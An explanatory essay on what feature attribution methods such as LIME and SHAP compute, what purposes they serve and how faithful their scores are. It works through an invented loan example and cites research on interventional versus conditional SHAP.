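# What feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP are for, and whether the goals of interpretability need rethinking

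## What is a feature attribution, and what do people want from one?

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of the most accurate models combine their inputs in so many ways that nobody, including their developers, can follow how they produce a particular output. One response is to use feature attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributed to one of a trained model's predictions. A feature is an input to the model, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a patch of an image. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both belong to the field called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI).

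Developers use these scores to look for faults, professionals use them to decide whether to accept a prediction, companies use them to give customers reasons, and scientists use them to look for patterns in nature. A method can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. Critics within the field now argue that researchers no longer consider these uses and judge explanations by measures that don't help with any of them.

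### A loan decision and its attribution

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. For each new applicant the model takes six features and outputs an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The average output over past applicants is 0.70, and the bank lends to anyone at 0.50 or above. One applicant, Dana, comes out at 0.45, and the bank turns her down. An attribution in the style of SHAP for that prediction might look like this (the bank and the numbers are invented):

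| Feature | Dana's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | −0.17 |
| Late payments in the last two years | 3 | −0.12 |
| Branch code | 114 | −0.06 |
| Average age of accounts | 4 years | −0.02 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.04 |
| Income | $58,000 | +0.08 |

The scores add up to −0.25, which is the distance from the average output of 0.70 to Dana's 0.45. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, made this adding-up a requirement:

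f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction for the input x, M is the number of features, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value, which is the expected output when no feature is known. LIME also gives each feature a signed weight, but its weights need not add up exactly to the prediction.

The −0.17 beside Dana's debts in the table applies to this model and this applicant, so it is part of a local explanation, an explanation of one prediction. It doesn't show that debt causes default. It also doesn't mean Dana would gain 0.17 by clearing her debts, because in most models the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. For the same reason, another applicant with the same debts could get a different score for them. When the input is a text, the scores attach to words, and when it is an image, they attach to pixels or patches. Software usually draws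 the image scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations, used a very similar case. The researchers used a neural network trained on six features from a public dataset of home-equity credit lines. They presented it to participants as a model for credit-card limit increases, because participants were less familiar with the original task.

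An attribution of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, because the bank trains whatever model it likes and then computes the explanation without changing the model. The alternative is an interpretable model, which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe as one whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and cited interpretability as a reason. He also warns against assuming that a linear model is interpretable, because one with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

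Feature attributions differ from two other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank that would have lent if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Such an explanation contains no scores and leaves out every feature that stays the same. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, whereas LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP only feed the model inputs and record its outputs.

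### What the inventors of LIME and SHAP promised

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) out of concern that people won't use a model they don't trust. They distinguished between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it, and they offered LIME for both.

Their example of trust in a single prediction is a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction. For trust in a whole model, they proposed showing people a small, varied selection of explained predictions.

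Ribeiro and colleagues also promised that explanations would help developers choose between two models, see why one of them shouldn't be trusted, and fix it. One of their examples, taken from earlier work, is a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID gets excellent test results but is useless on new patients. They argued that this would be very hard to notice from the predictions alone, but easy to notice if the ID appeared at the top of an explanation. In another example, they trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism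 class.

The audience included doctors, developers and people with no expertise in machine learning, whom the authors recruited for some of their experiments. The authors required an explanation to be interpretable, and granted that this depends on the reader. A specialist may cope with a small probabilistic network, while a layperson wants a few weighted features. The explanation also had to be locally faithful, meaning that it matches how the model behaves near the input in question.

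Lundberg and Lee opened their paper by saying that interpreting a model's output correctly fosters appropriate trust in users, shows how to improve the model, and helps people understand the process being modelled. They then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one mathematical form, and that within this form only one way of assigning scores meets three conditions, one of which is the adding-up in Dana's table. These conditions govern how to divide a prediction among the features and don't involve users or tasks, so the theorem could be correct even if the scores provided none of the three benefits. Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies, but these tested whether SHAP's scores agreed with human intuition better than those of rival methods, not whether the scores helped anyone trust more wisely or build a better model.

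### Five purposes

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) collected the uses for explanations named in the literature: debugging, trust, recourse for people affected by a decision, scientific discovery, and teamwork between people and AI. They complained that researchers treat each as a single problem when it contains many. The division below is still coarse, but it separates the purposes by who asks, what they ask, and what would count as a good answer.

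The first purpose is finding faults. A developer or an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. In Dana's table, the developer should notice the branch code. Suppose branch 114 used to handle customers who were already behind on their payments, so its code was correlated with default in the training data, but it has served ordinary applicants since a reorganisation. The model has then learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound basis for the decision. An attribution succeeds here if it leads the developer to real faults, doesn't suggest false ones, and results in a better model. Developers also have more modest questions, like the data scientist who told Bhatt and colleagues about having 60 features and wondering whether five would work equally well.

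A loan officer who has a model's prediction must decide whether to rely on it. Success means appropriate reliance, which is following the prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is a stricter standard than acceptance. Ribeiro and colleagues cited evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept movie recommendations, but acceptance would also rise if explanations led people to accept bad ones. Lipton questioned what "trust" means. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, then accuracy figures should be enough and explanations add nothing. A more useful definition considers which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over the decision does little harm if the model errs where people also err, but a person should stay in charge if it errs where people would have been right.

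Dana asks why the bank refused her, whether the reason was proper, and perhaps what she could do about it. To justify the decision to her, the bank owes her a reason that is true and that she can understand and use. Lipton says that when someone has a right to contest a decision, a useful explanation must rest on claims that could be shown to be false if they were. There must also be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are wrong. Dana's satisfaction is poor evidence that the bank has given her such a reason, because a false one could satisfy her too.

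A fourth group of users wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on, rather than about the model itself. Scientists train a model on data about a disease or a material and hope to learn which factors matter in it. An economist at the bank might hope to learn why people default. These users succeed when a hypothesis they draw from the model survives an independent test. *Explainable AI* (2026) describes explanation in this role as a way to transfer abstractions from machines to humans. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, lists confirming existing knowledge and discovering new knowledge among the purposes of explanation, and warns that it can also produce false knowledge.

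That danger exists even when the explanation describes the model perfectly. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. An attribution that gave asthma a protective score would have described the model correctly, but a reader who concluded that asthma itself protects patients would have been wrong. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have put those patients in danger.

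The fifth purpose is to describe what the model computes from its inputs. The user is a researcher or an auditor, and the standard is faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. One way to check this is to test whether a person who has read the explanation can predict how the output will change when an input changes.

Of the other four purposes, finding faults does seem to depend on this last one, because a developer can't repair a dependence that the method has made up. But faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a counterfactual that is perfectly faithful to the model but requires changing something a person cannot alter, such as age. They also allow that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output may not need a faithful account of the model at all.

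### Where the purposes pull apart

The bank now has to write to Dana. A sensible letter would tell her that her debts are high for her income and that she has made three late payments. Both statements are true, they match the two largest scores, and she can act on them. The letter would leave out the branch code, since it would mean nothing to a customer and a short letter reads better.

The branch code is the line that matters to the developer. If the effects added up (in a real model they may not), removing its −0.06 would raise Dana's score to 0.51, and she would get the loan. So the letter omits the fault that led to her refusal, and the more convincing it is, the less likely she is to complain and prompt an investigation. The developer's evidence might be a few thousand attributions with a suspicious pattern among the branch codes, which would be of no use to Dana as a letter.

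Lipton points out that people can improve a credit score without becoming any better at paying their debts. For example, they can ask for a higher credit limit and keep their spending the same, which lowers their debt ratio. The more exactly a lender explains in its letter which inputs count, the easier this gets. If enough applicants do it, the model stops predicting repayment.

Different people may need different methods. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) consider a loan application. The loan officer wants to check that a recommendation to approve is justified, so they suggest showing the officer similar past applicants who were also approved. The applicant wants an explanation in terms of the features of his own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later paper on the same software toolkit, adds a data scientist, who may want an interpretable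 model of the overall behaviour and has no special interest in any one customer.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the disagreement over what "explainable" means to the existence of several communities with different intents, and judges their concerns to be broadly compatible, though not identical. That is partly right in Dana's case. One complete and faithful attribution could supply both the letter and the fault report, provided somebody at the bank reads all of it. But the two uses conflict when a bank picks or tunes a method because customers like its output, and then gives the developer the same output as evidence about the model.

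Lipton raised the general problem in 2016, the year LIME appeared. He reviewed the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretability and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some wanted trust. Others wanted clues about causes, models that would hold up under changed conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or fair decisions. He thought these goals all reflected a gap between what developers train a model to do, which is to predict well on test data, and what people care about once it is in use. People ask for an explanation when they care about something they can't put into the formal objective. For example, a bank can measure prediction error to several decimal places but has no such number for whether it treats people fairly.

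He found that the methods did not match the motives. Some aimed at transparency, an understanding of how the model works, and others at post-hoc explanations that might be informative without revealing how it works. Researchers claimed interpretability for either kind, often without saying which sense they meant or which need they were trying to meet. Little of the published work addressed contesting a decision. He asked that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

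He was especially wary of methods that developers optimise to please readers, because these could produce plausible but misleading explanations, whether or not anyone intended it. He compared this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised discrimination. The comparison doesn't show that LIME or any other method does this, but it does show why a reader's approval can't settle whether an explanation is true.

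### Who used explanations in practice

Whereas Lipton read papers, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described their hopes for them. The other thirty or so, mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, described what their organisations had done.

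Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and its most common form was Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. The users were mainly the engineers who had built the models and wanted to check them before release. Of the eight deployments the authors tabulate, five served engineers, three served other professionals (loan officers, insurance risk analysts, content moderators), and none served the people the decisions were about.

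One organisation worked with lenders on credit-risk models, so its routine is close to Dana's case. Before a model went live, risk analysts there reviewed Shapley values to check whether the model used the features a human would use for the same task. Customer-support staff could in principle turn the same scores into sentences such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but applicants did not yet receive them as the reason for a decision. The organisation had compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition. That clash is a reasonable cause for unease, but it is weak evidence about the model, because a model that works in an unexpected way *should* get an unexpected explanation. Organisations generally checked explanations in this way, implicitly treating the judgement of domain experts as the truth.

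The interviewees had reasons for keeping explanations internal. Attributions could reflect spurious correlations, which engineers want to see but companies would rather not disclose. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private data. More fundamentally, Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist described explainability as something senior management promoted, and at times it had become a box-ticking exercise.

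The interviews, reported in a 2019 paper, covered only explanations of single predictions and drew heavily on one non-profit's members. Seven years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents most often named understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust as goals. Debugging was close behind, and far fewer named compliance with regulations. "Enhancing trust" was the survey's wording for one of the answers, and it doesn't distinguish people who wanted users to rely on a model when it was right from people who wanted users to rely on it more.

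## How do LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers?

LIME and SHAP both switch off some of a model's inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes. They repeat this many times with different inputs off, then turn the results into one score per feature. The scores depend on how the method calculates them from the results and on what "off" means.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve the loan) if the applicant has a job, has missed no payments and owes less than 40% of income, and 0 otherwise. One applicant meets all three conditions. This model is too simple to need an explanation method, but it makes a good test because a reader can check every number by hand.

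### LIME step by step

LIME starts by describing the input as a list of simplified features that can each be on or off. In a text, the features are words, and LIME turns a word off by deleting it. In an image, the features are patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and LIME turns a patch off by greying it out. The model itself may work on different features, such as long lists of numbers that represent words.

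A debt ratio can't be deleted this way. For tables, LIME divides each feature's range in the training data into bins, by default four with equal numbers of people in them (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). The simplified feature is on when a value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. If Dana's debt ratio of 46% is in the top quarter, LIME's weight for it is the weight for being in the top quarter rather than below it.

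Next, LIME generates random variations of the input and runs the model on each one. For texts and images, it switches off a random number of randomly chosen features. For tables, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. With 5,000 variations, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

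Variations close to the original input should count for more, so LIME gives each variation z a weight that falls with its distance D from the input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls, and so how large the neighbourhood is. Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that best imitates the real model f on these weighted variations. It minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

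where z′ is the on/off description of the variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper g is a weighted sum of the on/off features, and the penalty forbids more than K non-zero weights. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. LIME therefore selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The fitted model g is the surrogate model, and its weights are the explanation.

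The loan model has only eight combinations of conditions, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting surrogate gives each condition a weight of 1/4, with a constant of −1/4:

| Conditions on | Number of combinations | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The 1/4 is the difference between two averages. The model approves one of the four combinations that include a job and none of the four that don't, so having a job raises the average output from 0 to 1/4. The same is true of the other two conditions.

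In the last row, which is the applicant's own, the surrogate outputs 1/2 and the model outputs 1. No weighted sum can match this model on all eight combinations, because each condition matters only when the other two hold. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested measuring the surrogate's error and showing it to the user. They also pointed out that some behaviour can't be explained by any choice of weights. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off can't show this, because the tone is in every patch.

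### The settings that LIME leaves to the user

Equal weights correspond to an unlimited neighbourhood. A narrower one changes the loan explanation a lot. In this table the squared distance is the number of conditions switched off, and the surrogate is again an exact fit to all eight combinations, without a penalty:

| Width σ | Weight of each condition | Surrogate's output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
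| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Each weight is 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²))². With a very narrow neighbourhood, the fit depends almost entirely on the applicant's own combination and the three that differ from it by one condition. Each weight then approaches 1, which is correct in the sense that losing any one condition would lose the loan. A weight of 0.25 is also correct, as the average effect of a condition over all combinations. A user who sees the weight but not the neighbourhood's width can't tell which of these two quantities it is closer to.

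With the default width for tables, the weighting is not very local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives this width as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg write the weights with an extra 2, as exp(−D²/2σ²), and note that the software measures D between the on/off descriptions. Under this formula, a variation that differs from the applicant on every feature still gets about half the weight of an exact match. For the image version, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that at large widths a patch gets a large positive weight when the model's output is much higher with the patch than without it. The 1/4 in the loan example is a difference of this kind.

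Garreau and von Luxburg also tested LIME on a model where the right answer is known. The model had ten features and computed 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the first two features mattered equally, in opposite directions, and the other eight had no effect. LIME correctly gave weights near zero to those eight. But with the width set to 1, the weights of the first two were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the weight of the second feature vanished, although the model depended on it as much as before.

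This happens because of the binning. Each weight reflects the difference between the outputs inside the applicant's bin and those outside it. If the applicant's value is in a middle bin, the values outside it are higher on one side and lower on the other, and at certain widths the two sides cancel. Garreau and von Luxburg used plain distances between inputs instead of the software's default and left out the penalty, so the exact numbers don't apply to ordinary use. However, they expected features to disappear even more readily with a penalty. They advised against reading much into the size of LIME's weights and knew of no principled way to choose the width.

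Since the variations are random, two runs on the same input can also give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, lists this sampling among the reasons to doubt an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of variations, so using four times as many halves it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* showed that the weights settle on fixed values for any model, given enough variations. Those values still depend on the width and the bins, so a user who repeats a run and gets the same answer has checked only the sampling.

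### SHAP step by step

SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the participants are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and a base value.

Imagine that the features become known one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when it becomes known. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, with M features:

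φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain feature i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose what to use in place of the unknown features.

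For the loan, the simplest choice is to fill each gap from a baseline applicant who meets none of the conditions. The output then stays at 0 until all three conditions are known, when it becomes 1, so the last condition to become known is credited with the whole increase. Each condition comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 on average. The scores add up to 1, the model's output.

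A different comparison produces different scores. Suppose that 90% of past applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, and SHAP fills in missing values from those applicants. The base value is then 0.9³, or 0.729, the share of applicants who get the loan. The three conditions split the remaining 0.271 equally, so each gets about 0.09. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes SHAP scores as statistics, summary numbers like a mean, that depend on a model, a distribution of data and a particular input. People tend to forget the distribution. "Having a job contributed 0.09" is incomplete unless it also says which people SHAP compared the applicant with.

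This can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a refused applicant who wants to know what she could change. If the baseline uses her own age, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation contains only things she can change. But somebody has to pick the baseline, and sometimes there is no obvious choice.

### The axioms and the uniqueness result

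A user could divide up a prediction in endless ways. Lundberg and Lee justified this one by stating that only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions on the scores. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up as they do in Dana's table. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score must not fall.

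That is not quite right. Lundberg and Lee built on an older theorem that also required symmetry, meaning that features with interchangeable roles get equal scores, and they claimed that this requirement was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample that, like the loan model, is a product of three conditions. Suppose the conditions are added in only one order, say job, payments, debts, and each is scored by the change it makes. The scores are 0, 0 and 1. They add up correctly and the method is consistent, but they are not Shapley values. The theorem holds if symmetry is required again.

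*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gets the same result from a different list of conditions: efficiency (the scores account for the whole output), linearity, nullity and symmetry. Linearity means that if a model averages several smaller models, its scores are the average of theirs. Nullity means that a feature with no effect on the output scores zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi's larger complaint is that people overestimate what the theorem proves. It shows that Shapley's formula is the only acceptable one *once v is fixed*, but not how to choose v. They found so many choices in use, with such different results, that they called the uniqueness result meaningless. That is too strong, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing up a given v. But a company can't defend its scores by citing the theorem unless it also defends its choice of v.

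The scores are easy to interpret, at least for simple models. If the model is a weighted sum and missing features are filled in without regard to the known ones, the score of feature i is its weight times its distance from the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). If Dana's bank used such a model, subtracted 0.01 for each percentage point of debt ratio, and had an average applicant at 29%, her score for debts would be −0.01 × (46 − 29) = −0.17, as in her table. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call results like this reassuring sanity checks. They also prove the claim in their title, which rules out informative post-hoc explanations for the complex models people most want explained.

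### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP make it computable

Shapley's formula needs the model's output for every subset of features. Dana's six features have 64 subsets. Thirty features have over a billion.

KernelSHAP, which works with any model, is LIME with different settings. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted fit gives exact Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and gives a combination with k of M features on the weight

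(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when no feature is on and when all are. In practice this forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two combinations, and so makes the scores add up. When there are too many combinations to run, KernelSHAP estimates the fit from a sample of them.

In the loan example, which has three features, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the six combinations in between, so they count equally, as they did in the LIME-style fit. The only change is that the surrogate must now output 0 with every condition off and 1 with every condition on, which raises each feature's weight in the surrogate from 1/4 to 1/3. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's settings as heuristic and show that in general they don't produce Shapley values.

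TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only for models made of decision trees. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the algorithm, which passes through each tree once and keeps track of the share of all feature subsets that would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the subsets one by one. Its running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth, while the plain formula's running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

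Other versions of SHAP can sacrifice accuracy for speed. DeepSHAP, the version for neural networks, calculates Shapley values for each small part of the network and combines them. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that when a model multiplies three features, as the loan model does, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. If the network first multiplies job by payments and then multiplies the result by debts, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies payments by debts first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the two networks give the same output for every applicant.

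Neural networks also allow methods based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Many saliency maps plot the gradient at the input itself. Integrated Gradients instead starts from a baseline, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Its scores also sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the input. Like SHAP, it needs a baseline. It can't explain tree models, because they have no useful gradient. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can give different scores even with the same baseline. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, Sundararajan and Najmi report scores of 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients, and 170 and 46 from Shapley values.

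### Two ways to leave a feature out

The longest argument about SHAP is over how to fill in the features that are left out. Suppose a model uses two flags, one for high income and one for a wealthy postcode. In the data the flags always agree, and each is 1 for half of the people. The model ignores the postcode and outputs 10 times the income flag. An applicant has both flags at 1, so the output is 10 and the base value is 5. The disagreement is about how to share the extra 5 between the two flags.

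Interventional SHAP draws an unknown flag's value from the whole population, whatever the value of the known flag. If only the postcode is known, the income flag is still 1 half the time, and the expected output stays at 5. Once the income is known, the output is 10 whatever the postcode. So income gets 5 and postcode gets 0.

Conditional SHAP fills in an unknown flag based on the known one. Anyone with a postcode flag of 1 also has an income flag of 1, so if only the postcode is known, the expected output is already 10. Whichever flag comes first now gets the full 5, and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, each flag gets 2.5.

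| What is known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Income flag only | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode flag only | 5 | 10 |
| Both flags | 10 | 10 |

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. Features are rarely independent in real data. The original SHAP paper contains both versions, which has added to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation, but found it hard to calculate, so they approximated it by assuming independent features, which yields the interventional version.

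### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They used the same example of two flags, without the factor of 10, and found it unacceptable for a feature the model ignores to get a score. Their argument uses a distinction from causal inference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. A person who sees a wealthy postcode can infer something about the applicant's income, but typing a different postcode into the bank's computer does not change the income typed beside it. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe affect one another in the world, so one should find out what an input does by setting it and leaving the others alone. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers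 from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version, and they note that SHAP's software for trees had by then changed in line with their view.

Sundararajan and Najmi also worried that a bank checking its model for fairness might see conditional SHAP give a large score to a forbidden feature it had kept out of the model, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP, calculated from the training data, gave nonzero scores to the other seven too.

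They also found a practical defect in calculating conditional expectations from data. The calculation needs other people who share the known values, and when measurements are precise there may be none. If nobody else has Dana's exact income, her income alone identifies her, and the same goes for her debt ratio or any other unique value. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so all the features end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Treating nearby values as matches avoids it, but the scores then depend on how "nearby" is defined.

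Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible inputs. To calculate the scores for the two flags, it uses people with both a high income flag and a poor postcode flag, who don't exist. Training doesn't correct the model's outputs for such cases, so those outputs can be arbitrary, but they still go into the scores.

This objection is strong, but conditional SHAP can't distinguish the first model from a second one that outputs 10 times the *postcode* flag. The two models give the same output for everyone in the data, and conditional SHAP gives both the same scores, 2.5 and 2.5. Interventional SHAP gives 5 and 0 to one and 0 and 5 to the other, and it can separate them only because it tries inputs that never occur. Dana's branch code, which stopped correlating with default when the bank reorganised, shows when this is useful. It makes no practical difference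 which of two correlated features a model uses until the correlation breaks. One of the models then fails, and the developer would want to know beforehand which one.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued that neither version is right in general. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only features that it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. They ran an experiment for each version.

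They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, set the top features to their average values one after another, up to ten, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to inevitable, because on the scale they used, the model is a weighted sum, and setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its interventional score. The experiment shows that the interventional version measures the effect of changing one input and nothing else, which is a fair thing to ask about a bank's model, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one thing about her finances and keep the rest fixed.

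The researchers took gene-activity measurements from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response, so they knew which genes determined it. The response was the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict it and ranked the genes by average SHAP score. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, and both did better than chance. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, sometimes including the gene that matters. Conditional scores assign some credit to the dropped genes. But when the researchers switched to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes than they had with Lasso. A scientist can therefore get much of the benefit of conditional scores by choosing a suitable model,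 without estimating conditional expectations.

The choice of model matters to such a scientist anyway. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to identify heart-attack patients among 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The models were about equally accurate, and SHAP ranked the same three features near the top overall, but the rankings of other features differed. Body mass index was last of ten in two of the models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. SHAP is not at fault if the models really do use body mass index differently, but the disagreement means that none of the four rankings can be taken as a ranking of what matters for heart attacks.

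Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores can also help auditors detect unfairness. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four features in an American health survey, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index a score, because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor could take such a score as a warning that the model may be relying on race through substitutes. The auditor would need to know which version of SHAP was used, because the interventional version always gives an omitted feature a score of zero. Simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, can also find substitutes, and Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most explanations of a model.

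## Do the numbers describe what the model computes?

A developer can calculate both interventional and conditional SHAP correctly and still get two different sets of scores, because the two versions measure different things. An explanation can therefore be accurate about one aspect of a model and misleading about another. It can also be convincing without being accurate about any aspect of the model.

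### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning that the model never used.

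Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need one. The credit-risk organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed tested plausibility when it compared LIME with Shapley values by asking which fitted human intuition. Lundberg and Lee's user studies also tested plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite the SHAP paper as an example of work that confuses it with faithfulness.

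Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those predictions, and so make better decisions. The highlights have nothing to do with what the model used, so they would mislead a developer trying to understand the model, even though they would help a loan officer decide which predictions to trust.

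A review of how researchers test faithfulness found three assumptions behind the tests and endorsed none of them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. DeepSHAP fails by this standard because it gives different scores for two networks that multiply the same three conditions in a different order. But the networks compute the product in different steps, and someone who wants to know about those steps might want the scores to differ.

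Another assumption is that a model processes similar inputs in similar ways when they get similar outputs. An explanation that changes completely between two nearly identical applicants would then be unfaithful. Heatmaps also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is false for the loan model that requires all three conditions.

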